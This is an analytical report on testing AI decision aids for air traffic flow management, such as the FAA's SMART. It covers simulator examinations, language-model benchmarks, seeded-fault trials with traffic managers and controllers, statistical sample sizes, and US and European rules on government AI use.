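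The design rules out the most direct way SMART could cause a loss of separation. SMART does not instruct pilots or recommend turns to controllers, and it cannot change the aircraft positions on their screens, so a controller with two minutes to resolve a conflict will not be weighing its advice. The experiments on resolution aids therefore have little bearing on SMART, and those on people who rely on incomplete information are more relevant.

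Human review should also stop some bad recommendations, but three reviews may not be much better than one. Suppose the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers would each catch half of the bad recommendations on their own. If their chances of catching an error were independent, only one in eight bad recommendations would get through. But if all three looked at the same display and it omitted a route closure, they would tend to miss the same errors, and close to half could get through. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because two others are doing the same job.

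Local managers are probably the most valuable reviewers in this chain because they may have information the software lacks, such as that a radio is unreliable or that a controller has just gone home ill. That advantage disappears if they start approving recommendations by habit. A year of good recommendations could easily create such a habit, much as years of uneventful visual separation did at the Washington tower.

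Reviewing every recommendation also doesn't catch the ones SMART fails to make. If its forecast for a sector is too low, it may recommend no change, and the specialists have nothing to review. Someone then has to spot the overload from another source, such as the sector alerts that the FAA's flow system already produces. Those alerts are a safeguard while they use separate data. But the FAA plans to make Flow Management Data and Services the backbone of the Command Center, and if SMART and the alerts both come to rely on it, the same bad data could prevent both the recommendation and the alert.

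When people notice an overload late, they can still stop more flights from taking off. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* lists keeping a sector or centre from nearing saturation as one reason for a ground stop. A facility can order a local ground stop if the affected facilities are all within its area and the problem is expected to last no more than 30 minutes, but it must first explore alternatives and notify the Command Center. A ground stop does not help with flights already in the air. Traffic managers can try to reroute those flights or open another sector, and controllers have to separate the aircraft that still arrive.

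## Tests of the AI on its own: simulator examinations and benchmarks

Testing the software before anyone relies on it could provide some of the proof that lawmakers wanted from the FAA. Testers give the software a traffic situation and compare its advice with what a good controller or planner would do. Such a test can estimate how many errors the software would make, but not how many of them users would catch.

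Omissions are harder to find this way than wrong answers, because a tester who checks only what a recommendation mentions can miss them, just as a user can. To find them, the tester needs to see all the traffic or have a list of everything a good answer must include. Published tests of air traffic AI differ a good deal in how well they meet this need, and none appears to cover SMART.

### An examination for trainee controllers, adapted for software

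Carvell and colleagues based their Machine Basic Training on the first course that NATS gives its trainees. The five-month course includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers started with the 39 objectives, such as identifying separation problems, that instructors assess in practical exercises. They held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to work out which parts of the job to test.

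| Area | What trainees must do | Tested on software? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft apart, using instructions that stay safe if no others follow | Yes |
| Controlling | Make good use of turns, climbs and descents | Yes |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for them | Yes |
| Coordination | Deliver aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Partly; the agreements are fixed in advance |
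| Communication | Speak to pilots clearly and correctly | No |
| Human factors | Respond well to training and to their own mistakes | No |

Developers can run their software on the 30 practice exercises as often as they like. The examination consists of three hidden 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each one, writes a report and grades every area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. "Mostly" allows for minor errors, while "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether the software was satisfactory in each area. The software must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can overlook a small slip but fail the software for a repeated flaw in technique.

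The examination leaves out communication and human factors, which makes sense for software that sends typed commands to a simulator. But software could pass it without making its advice clear or showing when it is unsure, and an aid that advises people has to do both.

Two smaller exclusions also matter. The simulator updates the record of each flight's instructions automatically, so the software is never tested on a flight whose altitude a controller forgot to enter. The software also does not have to follow the convention for eastbound and westbound altitudes, which the FAA's resolution aid did not follow either.

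Expert grades are useful only if experts broadly agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some controlled by human trainees and some by software. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both figures were clearly higher than for randomly shuffled grades. Instructors graded software about as consistently as they graded trainees.

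Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but "moderate" seems more accurate. Instructors can apparently tell good runs from poor ones, but two of them could still grade the same run differently. The check was also limited to individual grades and did not cover the assessor's final verdict.

### How Hawk and Falcon did

Two prototypes have taken the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft, then repeatedly varies the plans to find safer and more efficient ones. Neither learned how to make decisions from data, so there are no examination results yet for software that did.

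| Prototype and date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both prototypes failed on safety, although the assessors' comments record no loss of separation by either. Both would therefore have received full marks on a benchmark that counted only losses of separation. Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and on six occasions did not ensure separation, meaning the aircraft stayed apart but might not have if a pilot had responded late or the wind had changed. The assessor found several such situations in Falcon's runs too.

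The examination is therefore a good way to expose an incomplete plan. In the earlier example, a right turn kept aircraft A clear of B but took it towards C. An instructor watching the whole sector would probably notice that turn, even if the software corrected it before A and C lost separation. But the error in that example came from an outdated altitude for C, which the examination would not reproduce because it always gives the software correct records.

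It is also too short to find rare errors. With no losses of separation in 90 minutes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate in such exercises is still two an hour.

Hawk made encouraging progress between January and August. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft missed their agreed exit altitudes. The developers changed the rules after reading the assessor's comments, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed altitude. If the retest used the same three exercises, some of the improvement might not carry over to new traffic.

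The examination runs in a digital copy of British airspace, which Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) present in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. Small differences in how simulated aircraft fly could remove a conflict that an exercise was designed to include, so Carvell and colleagues compared the copy with the training college's own simulator. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

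### Language models in the controller's role

The largest recent test of language models in air traffic control covers radio conversation. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio traffic from a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay in a small Cessna. They gave each model the pilot's side of 36 exchanges, one transmission at a time, and the model replied as the controller.

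The study tested six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, and three closed ones, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its five sets of instructions ranged from a few lines to a long list of rules. Some runs also included a transcript of another flight as an example. Half the runs gave the model its own earlier replies, and the other half gave it the real controller's. Running every combination three times produced 19,440 replies.

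Another model, GPT-5.5, graded 4,500 of them from 1 to 5:

| | Open-weight models | Closed models | GPT-5.4, the best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the aircraft's callsign | 4.07 | 4.25 | 4.24 |
| Conciseness | 3.77 | 4.71 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 2.56 | 3.65 | 3.81 |
| Freedom from invented facts | 2.24 | 3.43 | 3.77 |
| Correctness | 1.74 | 2.71 | 2.86 |

The models were much better at sounding like controllers than at giving the right instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that this is dangerous because listeners may see no need to check a fluent instruction. Stronger models are available at the end of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

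The clearest omission came two-thirds of the way through the flight. After the pilot confirmed an altitude limit, the real controller ended radar service and told the pilot to contact Hayward tower. One model answered "Roger", as it had several times before, and left out the handover. "Roger" is an acceptable phrase, but the pilot would not have known to call the next tower.

Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, since each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the model gave the missing instruction. But the rules they gave the model probably contributed too. The longest set told it to answer "Roger" when the pilot read back "at or below 1400", and the pilot had just said almost exactly that. The model may have left out an essential instruction because it correctly followed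 an incomplete rule.

Models also invented radio frequencies, weather and traffic. One told the pilot of an airborne aircraft to taxi along a route apparently copied from the example flight at a different airport. Models invented more when they were shown the real controller's earlier replies, and their average score for avoiding invention fell from 2.9 to 2.4. The real controller had mentioned winds and pressure settings, so the models did too, but they made up the numbers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) lists invented facts and limited recall among the recurring problems in earlier research on language models for air traffic control.

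The study probably undercounts omissions. For each combination of model and conditions, GPT-5.5 graded only the 25 replies most similar to the real controller's, out of as many as 108. A bare "Roger" shares few words with a full instruction, so GPT-5.5 may never have graded many of the worst omissions.

An automatic similarity measure based on shared word sequences ranked the nine models almost as GPT-5.5 did (correlation 0.93), but the correlation for individual replies was only 0.52. For a measure meant to capture similarity of meaning, it was 0.09. A developer could use the word-based measure to choose a model, but not to screen out dangerous replies.

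Human grading had problems too. One expert regraded 180 replies and gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which may have increased their agreement. Even so, when one model's reply mentioned unreported traffic approaching a runway, GPT-5.5 gave it the lowest mark for invented facts and the expert gave it the highest.

Some of the low correctness scores reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. The models had no radar and could not have known about the bird flocks that the real controller at Hayward warned about. A good test for incomplete advice would therefore also reward an aid for reporting what information it lacks.

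### CHATATC, an early language model for traffic managers

Researchers began studying language models for flow management in 2024. In *CHATATC*, Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 86,842 records of ground delay programmes, which hold flights at their departure airports when the destination cannot take them all. They adapted GPT-4 to answer questions about past programmes. A traffic manager facing strong winds at Newark, for example, could ask what colleagues had done before. They made separate versions for Newark and San Francisco, each using only the 500 longest records for that airport.

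The researchers checked an early version's answers by hand against the 13 records they had given it and found that it extracted the details accurately. The San Francisco version correctly answered questions about the rate of a past programme or the reason for it. But when the researchers asked for the programme with the longest maximum delay, it returned one from 2009 with a delay of 784 minutes. A manual search found one with a delay of 1,444 minutes.

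That answer shows how an incomplete source can produce a convincing error. If the 1,444-minute programme was not among the 500 records, 784 may have been the highest figure the model had, and the user could not have known from the reply that most of the data was missing. Checking the 2009 record would not have exposed the mistake either, and the researchers found it only by searching outside the answer.

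The CHATATC paper reports no overall accuracy rate and calls for a standard for comparing language models in aviation. It also stresses that CHATATC is for settings that are not safety-critical. That description is reasonable when the tool is used to look up old programmes, but less so if a traffic manager uses its summary to decide how many arrivals an airport can take.

Button reports in *Aerospace America* that Max Li, one of the project's leaders, still warned afterwards that the model sometimes gave wrong answers and should not be used for decisions. The team had built a phone app for research with traffic managers and hoped the model would eventually suggest three or four ideas for a new plan. Michael McCormick, the former FAA manager, doubted that it would change much, because he considered ground delay programmes fairly easy to write.

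McCormick saw more promise in the team's second tool, which writes training scenarios about rare disruptions. Statistical models based on past weather and delays produce realistic numbers, and a language model turns them into a script. Li estimates that writing one by hand takes 15 to 20 hours. The scenarios could also test how a flow-management aid handles these disruptions. The team wants each scenario to include the appropriate response, but if a language model also writes the response, it could omit the same closed route as the aid being tested.

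### Generating traffic that exposes omissions

*AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate traffic for controllers. A program first simplifies a sector's routes into a network of points 20 miles apart. The model receives this network and a written request, such as one for four aircraft, two of them on crossing paths, and returns each aircraft's route, start time and speed. In the full version, it also sets altitudes.

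Another program then moves the aircraft along the network step by step. It records an interaction whenever two aircraft reach the same point at the same time or swap points, and checks whether the model produced the number requested. On ten artificial sectors, placing 30 aircraft at random created an average of 28.4 interacting pairs. When Gould and colleagues asked for none, GPT-5 produced none and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.9. Most models were much worse at creating an exact number of interactions, although GPT-5 and o3 came close.

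The most useful feature for testing advice is that the model can alter an existing scenario. In one example, a controller could have solved a conflict by climbing an aircraft to 28,000 feet. When the researchers asked for a harder version, the model added another aircraft that blocked that altitude. A tester could give both versions to a resolution aid. If it recommended the same climb in both, it would have failed to account for the added aircraft.

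The same method would work for flow management. Testers could give an aid two copies of an afternoon's traffic that differ only in whether one route is open, then check whether its plan changes. To test for stale data, they could close the route in the simulation but leave it open in the data the aid receives. The aid would then send flights towards the closure unless it compared several sources and detected the discrepancy.

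AirTrafficGen cannot judge advice on its own. Its 20-mile network is too coarse to show whether two aircraft pass 4 miles apart or 15, so testers would have to run the traffic in a finer simulator and decide what counts as a good answer. Gould and colleagues left unexpected events and assessment by controllers to future work.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) say in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that scenarios written by language models can add to the training data for Project Bluebird's agents. If the test scenarios also came from the same generator, an agent could score well and still fail on kinds of traffic that the generator never produces.

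### What an average score can hide

An average success rate can combine tasks that an aid does perfectly with others that it often gets wrong. In *ChatATC* (2024), Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues gave a language model the same two-aircraft conflict 150 times. It succeeded in all 50 runs in which it could change only altitude, 33 of the 50 for speed only, and 30 of the 50 for heading only, for an overall success rate of 75%. The speed and heading results varied even though the starting situation was identical, so a tester who ran the heading task once would have had a 60% chance of seeing it succeed.

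Similarly, partial credit can hide omissions. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine, in a simulated cockpit. It used the aircraft's handbook to list everything each task required, and ran each task three times. GPT-5.6-sol did best, meeting 93.5% of the goals on average, with any run that missed a critical goal counted as zero. But it completed only 72.6% of runs fully and safely, and succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of tasks.

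Across all models, two-thirds of failed runs met every critical goal but left something else undone. Models also often skipped a step they had completed in another run of the same task. They had no handbook or checklist, so a real aid with one might do better. Checking results against a list of required items would still suit air traffic control, because it exposes omissions that a judgement of overall quality could miss. For a proposed reroute, the list might include closed airspace, storms, the limit of every sector along the way and the age of the data.

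Even a strict pass-or-fail score can mislead if dangerous cases are rare. Suppose two aids each make 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them during storms:

| | Aid X | Aid Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,900 ordinary cases | 50 | 99 |
| Errors in 100 storm cases | 40 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 99.1% | 99.0% |

In this invented example, Aid X has the higher average accuracy but is wrong in 40% of storm cases. Average accuracy also counts a ten-minute detour and a turn towards another aircraft as one error each. Testers should therefore report results separately for difficult conditions and for dangerous errors.

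Tests of the AI on its own would also need many cases. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 recommendations, an aid would have to complete about 30,000 representative cases without a dangerous error. Instructors could not grade that many, but software could generate and check them, at least for errors that testers can define.

Testers can also draw cases from a flow-management aid by comparing its forecasts with the traffic that later arrives. They could run the aid alongside live operations without showing anyone its output. Keane and colleagues plan to feed live data to Bluebird's simulator in a similar way. However, planners' actions complicate the comparison. Suppose an aid correctly predicts that 50 flights will enter a sector unless planners act, and planners use another forecast to move 12 of them. Only 38 arrive, so the aid looks wrong,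 while an aid that missed those 12 flights and predicted 38 would look accurate.

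## How to test a flow-management aid with the people who use it

Tests such as the simulator examination by Carvell and colleagues leave out the people who would act on the software's advice. For a flow-management aid, these are traffic managers and sector controllers. Trials with both groups are expensive, and a bad plan could endanger live traffic, so it makes sense to begin with recorded data and move towards real use in stages.

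### From recorded days to live traffic

Replaying past days is the easiest way to start. Testers give the aid the data that planners had at, say, two o'clock on a stormy July afternoon, record its plan, and repeat this for later times that day. In a few weeks they can cover several summers of thunderstorms. But the aid must receive only what planners knew at the time. If an archive has replaced expected departure times with actual ones, the aid will look better than it is. Testing it on days that its developers used for training has the same effect.

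Replay can also show whether the aid is overconfident. Suppose the aid gives ranges that should contain the actual number of aircraft 90% of the time. Out of 200 ranges, about 180 should contain it, and if only 130 do, the ranges are too narrow. A single miss, such as a forecast of 15 aircraft when 19 arrive, is weak evidence because even good forecasts sometimes miss by that much. The forecasts should come from many different days, since one storm can make dozens of them wrong at once.

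Recorded traffic reflects the plans that real planners chose, so testers can only estimate what would have happened under the aid's plan.

The next stage is to run the aid alongside live operations with its output hidden from planners. This exposes problems that don't show up in cleaned archive data, such as a weather feed that stops for 20 minutes or a recommendation that arrives after the flights have left. Testers can count how often each kind of fault occurs and ask experienced traffic managers to compare the aid's plans with the ones planners used, without telling them which is which. This stage can't measure the catch rate, because planners never see the advice.

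A human-in-the-loop simulation can measure the catch rate, but real faults may be too rare to study. If one plan in 200 has a serious fault, a traffic manager would have to review 200 plans on average to see one. Researchers therefore seed faults by deliberately putting errors into the aid's output. This method is limited because participants know someone is watching them, don't have months of experience with the aid, and face only the faults researchers thought of.

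A provider can then let a few facilities use the aid on live traffic and log every recommendation, the age of its data, and whether staff accepted, changed or rejected it. The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself, since a low number could mean that the aid is good or that staff have stopped checking it.

Reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations helps tell these apart. Suppose staff override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them because of real faults. Reviewers then examine 95 of the 950 accepted recommendations and find 3 faults. This suggests that about 30 of the 950 were faulty and that staff caught about 50% of all faulty recommendations. With only 3 faults in the sample, though, the true catch rate could be from about 26% to 83%. The log also omits overloads that the aid failed to predict, so reviewers should examine busy sectors for which it recommended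 nothing.

Monitoring has to continue once the aid is in general use, because the software, the traffic and people's habits all change. Monitoring can find problems that are too rare to show up in a trial, but it is slow to detect a modest effect on safety. If a country had 500 losses of separation in the year before the aid and 550 in the year after, the increase could easily be chance. Comparing the aid's forecasts with actual traffic every week would show much sooner that the aid was getting worse. Repeating the simulation each year would show whether staff had become worse at catching the aid's errors.

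### A trial with three seeded faults

In a hypothetical trial, 24 teams each have a traffic manager and two sector controllers, in separate rooms connected by telephone. At two o'clock in the simulation, the traffic manager starts planning for traffic between four and five, with either 40 or 10 minutes to settle the plan. The clock then jumps to four o'clock, and the controllers spend an hour working the resulting traffic with their usual conflict-detection aid and short-term conflict alert.

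| Seeded fault | What the aid shows | The real situation | Where the manager could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale weather feed | A gap between two storms, based on data 45 minutes old | The gap has closed | A separate live weather display |
| Omitted sector closure | A plan that sends six flights through the sector | A radio failure has closed the sector to through traffic | The log of equipment faults |
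| Overconfident demand forecast | 14 to 16 aircraft at the peak | A sound forecast would be 12 to 20, and 19 arrive | The existing traffic forecast and the list of delayed departures |

Traffic managers must be able to find each fault using the information they normally have. Before the trial, researchers could tell a few experienced managers that each plan contains a fault and check that they can find it within 10 minutes. If they can't, a low catch rate in the trial would reflect the displays more than how carefully people check.

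Each team completes seven runs:

| Runs | Aid | Time to settle the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 40 minutes in one, 10 in the other |
| 2 | Working correctly | 40 minutes in one, 10 in the other |
| 3 | A different seeded fault in each | For the first fault, 40 minutes for half the teams and 10 for the rest; then alternating |

The runs without the aid contain the same kinds of problem, such as a closed sector that the manager has to notice using today's tools. The runs with a correct aid show how much it helps and whether managers also reject good plans.

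Managers might overlook a closed sector in 20% of runs without the aid, in 5% when the aid accounts for the closure and in 50% when it omits the closure. Using the aid would then reduce overlooked closures as long as it omitted fewer than a third of them. A trial that tested the aid only with faulty advice would have produced the 50% rate and made the aid look harmful.

Half the teams do their runs without the aid first and half do them last, to avoid the practice effect that could have distorted the results of Borghini and colleagues. The runs in which the aid is correct always come before those in which it is faulty, because managers need some reason to trust it before it fails.

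Researchers also have to decide beforehand what counts as catching a fault. A manager who rejects the route through the closed sector only because it is too long has avoided the fault by luck. The researchers could therefore ask what the manager changed and why after every run, including those without a fault, so that the question doesn't reveal that something was wrong. They need a separate definition for the overconfident forecast, because a manager cannot know at two o'clock that 19 aircraft will arrive. It would be reasonable to count noticing that several departures are uncertain and arranging for staff to open another sector.

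The trial includes sector controllers because the traffic manager does not see the final effect of the plan. If the manager misses the closure, the six flights may move into a neighbouring sector, leaving its controller with 21 aircraft instead of 15. The controllers can telephone the manager, who can still hold flights that have not taken off. A trial that stopped when the manager approved the plan would miss both the overload and the attempt to recover from it. The controllers should not know whether a plan came from the aid, because they might watch the traffic more closely if they knew it did.

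For each run, the researchers record whether and when the manager caught the fault, the highest number of aircraft in each sector, the minutes each sector spent above its limit, and any loss of separation. They should also record short-term alerts and conflicts that controllers resolved in the last two minutes. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) acknowledges that judging risk by whether aircraft kept their separation has not always revealed every danger. A bad plan can end without a loss of separation if, for example, a controller keeps 21 aircraft apart with three last-second turns.

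### What 24 teams can show

Suppose that 12 of the 24 managers catch their first seeded fault. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 31% to 69% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, and 29% to 71% by a more cautious method. Either result is enough to reject a claim that managers catch nearly all such faults, but the true rate could still be well below or well above half.

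The effect of time pressure is harder to establish. The trial might find that 8 of the 12 managers with 40 minutes caught the first fault, but only 4 of the 12 with 10 minutes did. A gap at least that big would occur by chance about 22% of the time even if time pressure had no effect. The trial would need about 97 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

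Careful managers are likely to catch more of the three faults than careless ones, so counting every fault for every manager gives 72 observations that are not independent. If managers caught 36 of the 72, treating the observations as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to between 39% and 61%. In the extreme case, where half the managers catch every fault and half catch none, the second and third faults add no information about how many managers are careful.

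Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. With *k* managers, *m* faults each and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same manager, it is

*km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With 24 managers, three faults and a correlation of 0.5, the 72 observations are equivalent to only 36 independent ones. The interval is then about 34% to 66%, barely narrower than with the first fault alone.

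Because of the first-failure effect, the later faults measure how well managers do once they have become suspicious. That is useful to know, but researchers should report those results separately from the first fault. If 12 of 24 managers catch the first fault, 18 the second and 21 the third, the combined catch rate is 71%, compared with 50% for the first fault alone.

Average time to catch can mislead as well. Suppose the 8 managers who catch the fault under the long deadline take 18 minutes on average, and the 4 who catch it under the short, 10-minute deadline take 6. Time pressure has not necessarily made anyone faster, because the short deadline excludes all catches that take longer than 10 minutes. A better measure is how many managers in each group have caught the fault by a given minute. By minute 10, that might be 3 out of 12 with the long deadline and 4 out of 12 with the short one,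 which is practically no difference.

The trial would measure sector load more precisely, because every run gives a number and each team can be compared with itself. If the peak is on average 1.5 aircraft lower with a correct aid than without one, and the standard deviation of this difference between teams is 3, the 95% interval for the average reduction runs from 0.2 to 2.8 aircraft.

Losses of separation would probably be too rare to compare between runs with and without the aid. The FAA's conflict-probe simulation had one in 96 runs, and at that rate the 168 runs in this trial would produce about two. Researchers would need roughly 2,200 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

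Showing that misses are very rare takes a similar effort. Suppose a provider wants to show that controllers working traffic planned with the aid miss fewer than one conflict in 1,000. If the true miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no misses in *n* independent conflicts would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 2,995 conflicts, so the provider would need about 3,000 with no misses to support the claim with 95% confidence. One miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700. Even if each of the 168 runs contained 10 conflicts, the trial would have only 1,680, and they would not be independent because each controller handled many of them.

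A provider can still estimate the effect on safety by combining evidence from several stages. Suppose that running the aid beside live operations shows a serious fault in 2% of the hours that sectors are open, and that participants in the trial catch half of such faults. Uncaught faults then affect 1% of hours. Assume that each one raises a sector's traffic from 15 aircraft to 18, and that in all other hours the aid smooths traffic enough to lower the average to 14.8. Under the en route model published by Murphy and colleagues, the error rate would rise by 57% in the hours with uncaught faults and fall by 3.3% in the rest. Overall, it would fall by 2.7%.

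The uncertainty about the catch rate hardly affects this result, since the overall reduction would be between 2.4% and 2.9% for any catch rate from 31% to 69%. The frequency of faults matters more, because the aid would increase errors if more than about 5.4% of hours had an uncaught fault. On a stormy afternoon with a stale weather feed, the share could be far higher. The aid might therefore reduce losses of separation over a whole year but cause them on the worst days. The calculation assumes that extra traffic causes the extra errors, which the model does not prove.

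### Binding rules in the United States

The main American rule on government use of AI is M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It binds federal agencies, including the FAA. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on safety, rights or certain other interests. OMB presumes that AI used in this way for the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems is high-impact.

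An agency can decide that the aid is not high-impact, but an official must explain the decision in writing and the agency must publish a summary. It could argue that flow management is not safety-critical, or that local managers make the decisions and the aid only informs them. The second argument has limited force, because OMB allows AI to be classed as high-impact with or without human oversight. If managers accepted 95% of plans unchanged, it would be hard to argue that the plans were not a principal basis for deciding where flights went. The override log would therefore help the agency classify the aid as well as assess its safety.

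OMB does not count software as AI if it follows only rules written by people, but it also states that no system is too simple to count. Calling a forecasting system "dumb AI", as Duffy did with SMART, would not exempt it.

Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the AI's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects. A reviewer who did not help develop the AI must examine the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. But the reviewer can work for the same agency, so the review is less independent than an outside audit. The agency must also train the people who operate the AI, monitor its performance and provide suitable human oversight. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the AI.

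An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but agencies must still follow the requirements where practicable.

The FAA's safety process has no such general exception for pilot trials. Its manual binds the employees and contractors of the Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control for the agency. Anyone who proposes a change that could affect the safety of air traffic services must describe it and consider whether it could create a hazard. If it could not, a written explanation may be enough. For a riskier change, a panel identifies the hazards, analyses and assesses the risk, and decides how to reduce it. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Organization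 Safety Management System* (2024), everyone on the panel needs safety training suited to their role.

The FAA lists new air traffic control systems, new functions for decision-support tools, and prototypes tested on live traffic among the changes that commonly need a panel. A 90-day live trial could therefore need a full safety assessment under the FAA's rules even if it qualified as an exempt pilot under OMB's. Some local changes can go through a shorter process, but not those that involve new systems. The FAA also cautions that a national assessment may not adequately cover hazards specific to one facility, which is a reason to test the aid with staff from several centres.

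The manual ranks ways of reducing risk, and the best is to remove the hazard by design. For a stale weather feed, the aid could stop recommending routes between storms when its weather data are more than 15 minutes old. A warning about the age of the data ranks lower, and an instruction telling staff to check the age ranks last. The FAA adds that training alone is normally not enough. Relying on managers to review every recommendation is therefore a weak remedy for a known data fault, particularly if nobody has measured how often the reviews catch it.

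M-25-21 does not require tests to include deliberate faults, and it sets no minimum rate for catching them, so an agency could meet the memo's testing requirement without finding out whether users notice bad advice. It is not publicly known whether SMART met OMB's or the FAA's requirements.

### European law, proposals and guidance

Europe has binding law on both AI and air traffic services, but the detailed rules connecting the two are unfinished. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although its obligations apply in phases. Aviation regulations bind air traffic providers whether or not their software uses AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to amend several of these regulations to cover AI, including Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic management.

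In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. They are not yet binding. EASA also publishes technical guidance in a concept paper, and released the second issue in March 2024. A draft third issue, released in June 2026, extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that may operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). Consultation on the draft closed in August.

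EASA explained the reasoning behind this work in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A flow-management aid that recommends plans for people to approve would fit Level 1 of EASA's four levels (0 to 3), because it assists a human decision. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, whether the expected human role is realistic, and how the provider will detect worsening performance after deployment. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Something like the seeded-fault trial could help answer these questions, but they are guidance and do not oblige a provider to run one.

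### Should planning tools face lighter tests?

There is a reasonable case for testing planning tools less strictly than aids that tell controllers how to turn aircraft. A traffic manager usually has an hour or more to find a mistake, and controllers still separate the aircraft if the plan fails. Each month of testing could also allow more overloads that a better aid would have prevented. The trial would also use traffic managers and controllers, who are already in short supply. If each team needed three days, including training, the trial would take 216 of their working days.

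Both OMB and EASA accept that the effort should match the risk. EASA also suggests that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

That condition is difficult to meet in flow management. A manager who checks a plan using the same weather feed as the aid has not verified it independently, and one who has 10 minutes may not verify it fully. Human review can justify lighter testing only if there is evidence that the review works, which the seeded-fault trial can provide. A planning error can also affect dozens of flights and several sectors at once, while a bad turn usually starts with one aircraft. The controllers who have to handle the extra traffic may have only minutes to do so, even if the planners had longer.

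The amount of testing needed could reasonably differ between functions of the same aid. A forecast that helps airlines adjust their timetables three months ahead gives others plenty of time to find mistakes, so replay and monitoring may be enough. Same-day rerouting around storms should go through the full simulation, because the data change quickly, planners have less time and some flights may already be in the air. A provider short of controllers could run the traffic managers' part first and use the 48 controllers only once the aid's displays had passed that test. It would still need the controllers before national use, because nobody else in the trial can show what happens when the extra aircraft arrive.
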